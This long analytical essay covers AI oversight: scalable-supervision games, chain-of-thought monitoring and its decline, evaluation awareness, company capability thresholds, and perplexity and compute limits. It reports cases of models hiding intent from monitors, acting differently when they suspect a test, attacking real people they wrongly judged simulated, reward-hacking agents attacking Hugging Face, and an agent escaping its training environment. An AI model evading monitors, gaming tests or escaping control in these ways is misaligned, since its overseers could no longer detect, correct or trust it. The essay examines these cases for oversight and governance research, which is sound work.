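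| Strong research, strong strategy | A takeover that the AI plans and equips by itself | Alignment that works before the system runs, or a decision not to build it |

A single training run could move a lab from the second row of this table to the fourth. The lab would need the stronger defences in place before that run, when its best evidence about the new model would be the behaviour of an older model with much less strategic ability.

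## How supervision gets harder as AI outgrows its supervisors

Approving a new model or inspecting a discovery before release protects people only if the inspectors can tell sound work from unsound work. This gets harder the more the AI's abilities exceed theirs, but how much harder depends on the kind of work.

A proof checker works however clever the author of the proof is, so people only have to make sure that the theorem means what they intended. Experiments give weaker protection, but a sceptical laboratory can repeat them, and a wrong theory will eventually make predictions that fail. No program can check an argument that an AI's goals will stay harmless once it becomes far more capable, and the decisive experiment would be to build the dangerous system and observe its behaviour.

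Carlsmith, in the essay that discusses the "alignment MVP", sorts research by how people evaluate it. They evaluate "number go up" work by checking whether a score improved, "normal science" (in which he includes mathematics) with experiments and formal methods, and "conceptual research" only by thinking and arguing about it. Much research on making AI more capable is "number go up" work, while a lot of alignment research resembles normal science. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as working out how AI might become dangerous or making the overall case that a system is safe. People have been poor at judging conceptual work, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy suggest.

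These categories depend on how the research can be checked, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

One commenter on the essay thought this underrated the role of concepts in ordinary science. They had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, because the problem was a false assumption about what one of them measured. Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests what the mistake might be, further experiments can test the idea. That is true, but someone has to think of it first, and a supervisor who understands the work less well than the AI is less likely to.

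### Supervision as a game between unequal players

Elo ratings, which chess players use to rank each other, give a simple model of the gap. The weaker side's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings. A supervisor who is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time. At 400 points the chance is 9%, and at 800 it is 1%.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applied this model to four games that imitate problems of supervision. In each game, one side tries to misbehave and the other tries to stop it. Language models played each other in both roles, and each model received separate ratings as a supervisor and as an opponent, based on its win rates. The paper then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

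Engels and colleagues expected skill at any game to go through three stages as a model's general ability increases. Below some minimum ability, the model can't play, and slightly more ability makes no difference. Above the minimum, skill rises in a roughly straight line. Eventually the model plays perfectly and can't improve further. A counting game showed all three stages. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so a model that knows this plays as well as any superintelligence could. If supervising an AI had a ceiling like this, it would stop getting harder at some point. Engels and colleagues assumed no such ceiling when they calculated the success rates for their four main games.

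| Game | The supervisor's task | Which side gained more from greater general ability | Estimated success when the AI is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one secret killer among them | Supervisors | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Supervisors | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | Opponents | 10.0% |
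| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping its developer | Supervisors | 9.4% |

These estimates are for a chain of supervision. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted to check an even stronger one. Every step has to work, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

A chain helps only if the game favours the supervisor when both sides have equal general ability. Suppose the game is even at equal ability, and each extra point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Supervision across a gap of 400 points then succeeds 9% of the time in one step. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed less than 6% of the time, so the chain lowers the chance of success. Now suppose the supervisor's task is easier, which gives it a head start of 400 points.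 Supervision across a gap of 800 points then succeeds 9% of the time in one step, but 33% of the time in four steps of 200 points.

Even with the best number of steps, the results in the four games were poor. Supervision succeeded in 51.7% of debates, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, and failed more than 85% of the time in the other three games. Engels and colleagues contrast the lack of numbers for AI with the American safety goal for nuclear reactors, which allows less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Developers would also have to keep control with each new generation of AI. If each generation brought a 10% chance of losing control for good, the chance of still being in control would fall below half by the seventh.

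In three of the four games, supervisors gained more from general ability than their opponents did, which is somewhat encouraging. The opponents gained more in Backdoor Code, but mainly because stronger models were better at writing programs that worked, and they did not hide their flaws any better.

The games leave out a lot. Engels and colleagues told the models to misbehave, and a model that follows such an instruction may act differently from one that learned to misbehave in training. The models also only had to describe an escape, which is much easier than carrying one out. The researchers measured only single steps and calculated the chains from those, so their estimates don't account for the possibility that one undetected failure makes the next more likely. The biggest limitation for supervising research is that every game ends with a known winner, so the experimenters could always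 find out whether the supervisor had been right. Nobody can do that with an untested theory of alignment.

Under this model, an AI that is strong in research but weak in strategy might be a poor liar, with a low rating in a game like Mafia. Its supervisors would still struggle to judge its scientific work, because the gap between them and the AI on that task depends on research ability.

In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team tried another approach, called weak-to-strong generalization. It trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models often outperformed the weaker ones. Other researchers have since extended the idea to vision models and worked on a theory of why it succeeds. Carlsmith describes how developers might use it. If people can check physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on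 those of difficulty 2. Good results are some evidence that it will also do well at difficulty 3. However, the method fails if the AI is deliberately misleading its testers.

### Hostile work and merely bad work

An AI that works against its supervisors to gain power is called a schemer. It might sabotage alignment research or hold back its best ideas. An AI that isn't a schemer can still do bad research, and Carlsmith lists three ways this can go unnoticed. The AI may play to its reviewers' biases (sycophancy), it may cheat on whatever test they use (reward hacking), or the reviewers may not understand its work well enough to judge it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 look more like reward hackers than schemers, since their goal was a test score.

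Bad work is hard to detect when the reviewers' own mistakes helped to produce it. If developers train an AI on their approval and approve too readily of a certain kind of argument, the AI will produce more arguments of that kind. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem could be catastrophic even if no AI ever schemes. It points out that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI research on these tasks would therefore contain systematic errors that nobody catches.

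The most important result is an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI will not be a schemer, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls an overall safety assessment. Nobody can measure this likelihood directly in a sufficiently advanced AI, so the estimate has to combine many indirect findings. Developers might deploy a misaligned system because of an assessment that is persuasive but badly wrong.

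A commenter on Carlsmith's essay described a related problem. When a researcher asks an AI whether a paper is missing an important idea, the researcher can usually check any idea the AI names, but has no way to confirm an answer that nothing is missing. The commenter had already seen models review work without mentioning serious confusions in it.

Deliberate flaws are harder to catch than honest mistakes because whoever adds them is trying to get them past the reviewer. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code, where a review good enough to find honest mistakes may miss a bug the employee meant to hide. This hardly matters if the reviewer has good reason to think the employee is doing their best. It is harder to get evidence that an AI is doing its best, and good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the AI may be behaving well only to pass them. Research that an AI holds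 back is even harder to detect, because there is nothing to review.

More careful reviewing helps with an AI's honest errors, but if the AI is scheming, developers need either much stronger checks or independent evidence about what it is trying to do. Scheming would also make experience with the AI in other fields a less useful guide to how it will perform on alignment, because it could be an excellent biologist and deliberately do poor alignment work.

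### The case for optimism

Carlsmith still thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, partly because the first automated researchers only need to match top human experts. He doubts that a huge team of average online workers could assess a new result in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AIs debate it. Human physicists might struggle just as much to review superhuman physics. But alignment researchers who review work at their own level are in a much better position.

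Carlsmith would also start with the research that people can test. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on supervision methods. They could find out when debates between AIs help a human judge, look for signs of scheming, and study what goes on inside a model. People could then use the improved methods to check conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build the first automated alignment researcher without relying on a major conceptual advance that nobody can test.

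Commercial pressure should help too. Companies want AI that can plan a business strategy or find new approaches to curing cancer, and they will struggle to judge that work for much the same reasons. What they learn may carry over to alignment. But they might automate AI research first and turn to biology only later, when the systems could be far more dangerous. Carlsmith adds that mistakes in alignment can do more harm, since a company can repeat a failed training run but may not recover from relying on a flawed safety case.

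He also finds it plausible that the first AIs able to do this research won't scheme, since they may work on limited tasks with short-term targets and have no long-term goals of their own. He disagrees with people who think that any AI capable of serious science would scheme by default, a view close to MIRI's. If these AIs do scheme, he thinks researchers may be able to detect the scheming and train it away. He considers it very dangerous to use a known schemer for alignment research, and would first look for another plan, such as holding back AI development.

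The most worrying objection in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay was that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate than capabilities research. Progress in capabilities eventually shows up in something measurable, such as a company's revenue, whereas people have only their own fallible judgement to assess progress in alignment. If so, working harder on automation wouldn't remove the difference in difficulty. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible and said it was one reason holding back capabilities is so important.

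Another commenter questioned Carlsmith's assumption that an AI able to take control could also do top-level alignment research. The commenter suggested that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at aligning AI. Carlsmith accepted that this may be true in some range of ability, but he doesn't focus on that case. His plan would be of little use in that range, because AIs would be able to take control before they could do the alignment research it relies on.

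### Reading a model's reasoning

When people can't judge an AI's work directly, they can look for evidence of what it is trying to do. One of the most useful sources has been its chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a second model could catch cheating and deception by reading this text, and suggested that this might be one of the few ways to oversee superhuman AI. The paper also found that penalising a model for bad thoughts didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent.

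Researchers from several rival companies were similarly cautious. In the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the method a "new and fragile opportunity".

Pachocki explains why it worked. If developers reward a model only for its results, and leave the reasoning alone, training gives the model no direct incentive to conceal bad intentions there. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. But Pachocki now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

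- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs and with the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so they can no longer keep the reasoning fully separate.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models solved mathematics problems without showing their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best previously tested model. AISI also found that recent models have more control over what they write in their reasoning, at least when instructed to use it. It has no figures for how often they do so in ordinary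 use.

Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon, like Astra, is harder to monitor than earlier versions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that models are getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Pachocki's view that Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is consistent with this. A well-aligned model needs less monitoring, but developers need good evidence to know that a model is well aligned, and reading its reasoning has been one of their main ways to get that evidence.

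Pachocki doesn't think the decline is necessarily permanent. He hopes OpenAI can learn which kinds of training make reasoning less reliable and train monitors with direct access to what happens inside the network. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

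### Models that suspect a test

Developers also learn about a model by testing it before release, assuming it will behave much the same way afterwards. This assumption is weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested. In AISI's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked more directly for an effect on behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice. The company found strong evidence of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.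 cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A rough calculation shows how much could depend on whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose that developers run 1,000 tests and see no dangerous behaviour. If the tests are typical of real use, the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous behaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of them, and its behaviour in those cases doesn't indicate how it would act otherwise, only 40 informative tests remain. The developers can then be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. This is close to the worst case, since behaviour in suspected tests is probably somewhat informative, but nobody can say how informative without measuring how a model's suspicions change its behaviour.

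Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which the older Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. When they recreated the incident in a simulation, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to think nothing is real.

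Pachocki expects general progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring. OpenAI has proposed monitorability as its first threshold for deciding whether development should continue.

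## Capability thresholds in company policies and proposed limits

The largest AI companies already have policies built around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a company expects the risk to change and promises stronger safeguards. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework. The policy dates from September 2023, and three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026.

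### How each company defines dangerous research ability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track how much AI speeds up AI research, because faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them. Their definitions differ a lot.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the speed at which AI capabilities improve. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

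OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each ability it tracks. A High ability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical ability creates a new kind of threat. In AI research, a model reaches High when its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what researchers had in 2024.

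A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a similar step took about twenty weeks in 2024.

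The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds for AI research. AI reaches one when it has sped up AI progress substantially compared with the historical rate, and the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the team's cost.

A company whose pace of progress had doubled would have met Anthropic's threshold, and perhaps DeepMind's, but would be far from OpenAI's fivefold mark. Thresholds based on pace also give late warning, because nobody can confirm a speedup until it has lasted a while. A threshold based on what a model can do might give earlier warning, but there is no agreed test for a superhuman research scientist.

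It is hard to tell from OpenAI's own figures whether its models have reached even the company's High level. Fortune reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. Those agents sound a lot like the assistant in OpenAI's definition of High. But researchers can run many more experiments without learning much more from them.

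OpenAI requires only strong security controls at the High threshold for AI that helps with AI research. At the Critical threshold, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them in April 2025, and OpenAI itself would judge when it had, so the rule doesn't guarantee a halt of any particular length.

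### Strategic ability in the frameworks

OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The path to harm must be plausible, the ability must be measurable, the damage must be severe, the danger must not have existed with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be immediate or irreversible. The second criterion is hard to meet for strategic ability, because there are hardly any good tests of it. OpenAI therefore might not fully track the ability that benwr considers the threshold to watch.

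In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, leaving that to its product usage rules. Some strategic abilities remain as "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical levels. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model meets it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional severe harm.

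| Part of strategic ability | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Outside the framework, except for social engineering during an autonomous attack | A threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Long plans without human direction | A research category | No separate threshold |
| Gaining resources and resisting shutdown | A research category | No separate threshold |
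| Deceiving or evading supervisors | A research category | Two levels of "instrumental reasoning" |
| Building coalitions over years | Not covered | Not covered |

DeepMind's levels of instrumental reasoning come closest to a test of whether a model could work against its developers. They depend on two abilities, situational awareness (working out and using the details of its own deployment) and stealth (getting around oversight). A model reaches the first level if it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, DeepMind can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches the second level if DeepMind couldn't rule this out even while monitoring the model's reasoning.

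These levels cover a model's ability to reason about its own supervision, but a model could do that well and still be very bad at politics. OpenAI's categories cover more of strategy but trigger weaker requirements. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI mainly requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, and only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked ability such as hacking. An AI that was brilliant at handling people but mediocre at technical work could therefore avoid that requirement. Anthropic has published separate reports on whether its models might sabotage its work, a risk that depends partly on how skilled the models are at deception.

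### How Anthropic reached its threshold

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

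METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it, so a lab could face much of the danger while still employing human researchers. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. In an updated review, METR noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

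By August, Anthropic accepted in its public risk report that AI had brought a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to a factor of two.

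In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models. Even if Claude's part took no time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the work would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead, which it probably does.

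Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a later, much closer investigation by METR, which ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

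The estimate rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to do the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was only 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

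METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Whether Anthropic has met a threshold of two could therefore depend on whether other causes count, and also on which period is used as the baseline. Progress on Epoch AI's index had already nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, so progress was already fast during METR's baseline period. Compared with the years before that period, Anthropic's recent pace might be three or four times as fast.

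Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since thresholds of this kind are meant to contain methods for speeding up AI research. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

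On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares. In an earlier version, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the new version that it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the amended filing, Anthropic had written in a technical report that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements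 can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast is sensible, because a company could be certain that its research had doubled in speed only after months at that speed. Even so, METR thinks Anthropic may already have passed the threshold by 15 July, nearly four months before the announcement. At twice the old pace, that is almost eight months' worth of progress. If a threshold marked the start of serious danger rather than an early warning, a delay like this could be disastrous.

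### OpenAI and critical hacking ability

OpenAI came close to a different threshold in August 2026, when it reported early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

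Under the framework, if a model has a Critical ability, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restricted Astra instead, and the computing power used to train Astra-class models fell by more than half, but not to zero. OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't yet apply, because it had said only that the model might have the ability. If a threshold takes effect only when a company firmly concludes that a model has an ability, the company has an incentive to remain unsure.

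OpenAI took stronger action in September, pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. The escape, rather than a test score, prompted the pause, which lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This competitive disadvantage explains why OpenAI now wants its rivals to accept the same limits.

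### A ceiling relative to people

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a condition for building superintelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and OpenAI wants to tie the first threshold to people's ability to monitor the models.

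The proposal applies even to AI with good intentions. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. People who rely on advice they can't evaluate have lost some control over their decisions, whoever gives it. Most companies, by contrast, would consider it acceptable to proceed if the AI were aligned.

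OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards the limits with perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki had made the case for perplexity eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from a single process, pretraining, in which it learns to predict a vast body of data, and that other techniques mostly use what the model learned there.

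Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The text is split into N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability p to each token after reading the ones before it. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(N)],

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

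OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Falling to 0.70 from the roughly 0.902 scored by OpenAI's 2025 model o3 would take about nine years at the old rate and sixteen months at the new one.

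*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central request that developers promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

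Constantin observes that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

### What perplexity misses

Companies' log-perplexity scores aren't directly comparable, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each assigning it a total log-probability of −130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.65, so the second looks much more advanced even though it predicts no better. Davidmanheim thinks a limit that didn't adjust for this would count against Anthropic, whose models use many more tokens per word. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment isn't hard, and dividing by characters instead of tokens would correct most of the difference.

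A larger problem is that pretraining is only one stage of training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set at GPT-4's pretraining score in 2023 would have permitted most of that progress.

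Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same criticism on 4 December and supported it with numbers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it can't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards, when a model learns to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report, lists his examples.

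| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

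GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in ability. GPT-4.5 had by far the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models, yet it scored 12 points below o3. A regulator who looked only at loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

Kaplan also objects that developers could change the measured loss by arranging training or formatting the evaluation differently. He adds that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks might be more dangerous than the progress it replaced. OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded increasingly complex cheating in the agents that attacked Hugging Face supports this concern.

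Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides an estimate of how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially if companies responded to a cap by putting everything into the later stages. That response would probably make the cap even less effective.

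Perplexity also doesn't measure research and strategic ability separately. It might track general ability well without showing whether the next improvement will be in chemistry or in deception. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

Kaplan would instead combine measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants to share data on them with OpenAI and others. These measures are closer to what people fear, and the one for evading monitoring covers part of strategic ability. They are also much harder to make. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the research speedup there, and still couldn't rule out a factor of 1.3 or 3. A test for evading monitoring could miss the models that are able to do it, since they may also recognise the test.

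Developers can track loss during pretraining and stop before they reach a limit. This would make loss a useful early warning alongside Kaplan's measures, but it would work poorly as the only limit.

### MIRI's limit on computing power

MIRI's technical governance team would limit the computation used to train AI rather than the capabilities that result. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 total operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing AI.

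These limits are deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that a limit set too high could have terrible consequences. MIRI thinks the first test to reveal a system capable of takeover might come too late to help. A limit on computing power applies before training begins, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the danger in time.

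Enforcement would rely on the chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Member states would locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a standard AI chip) outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the monitored level and about five years to reach the banned level. Someone could do modest research with such a cluster, but a secret project to build superintelligence would need many of them.

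Computing power becomes a worse measure of ability as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over two and a half years. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer. A limit of 10^26 would have allowed most of these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

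Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the most intrusive part of the plan and the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher can write down an idea for a better algorithm in a notebook, so the treaty would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find it.

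### Limits on ability and limits on computing power

The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether there is a useful period when AI can do valuable research but can't take over. If Ngo and Christiano are right that there is, MIRI's treaty would give up most of it. The treaty is meant to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research, which would also rule out the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI and Anthropic hope to build. A ceiling on ability would instead let people use AI up to the point where it became too dangerous. If MIRI is right, there is no such period, and a policy that waits for models to show warning signs is reckless.

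A ceiling on ability also works only if someone notices in time that a model has reached it. The record of 2026 is not encouraging. Anthropic had a numerical threshold, outside reviewers and a rule that let it act on expectations, yet it may still have been months late. OpenAI had promised in writing to halt at Critical, but when it had a model that might have qualified, it chose restrictions short of a complete halt. Both companies were more open about this than they had to be. But they were judging themselves with a lot of money at stake, and rivals who had made no such promise could have overtaken them.

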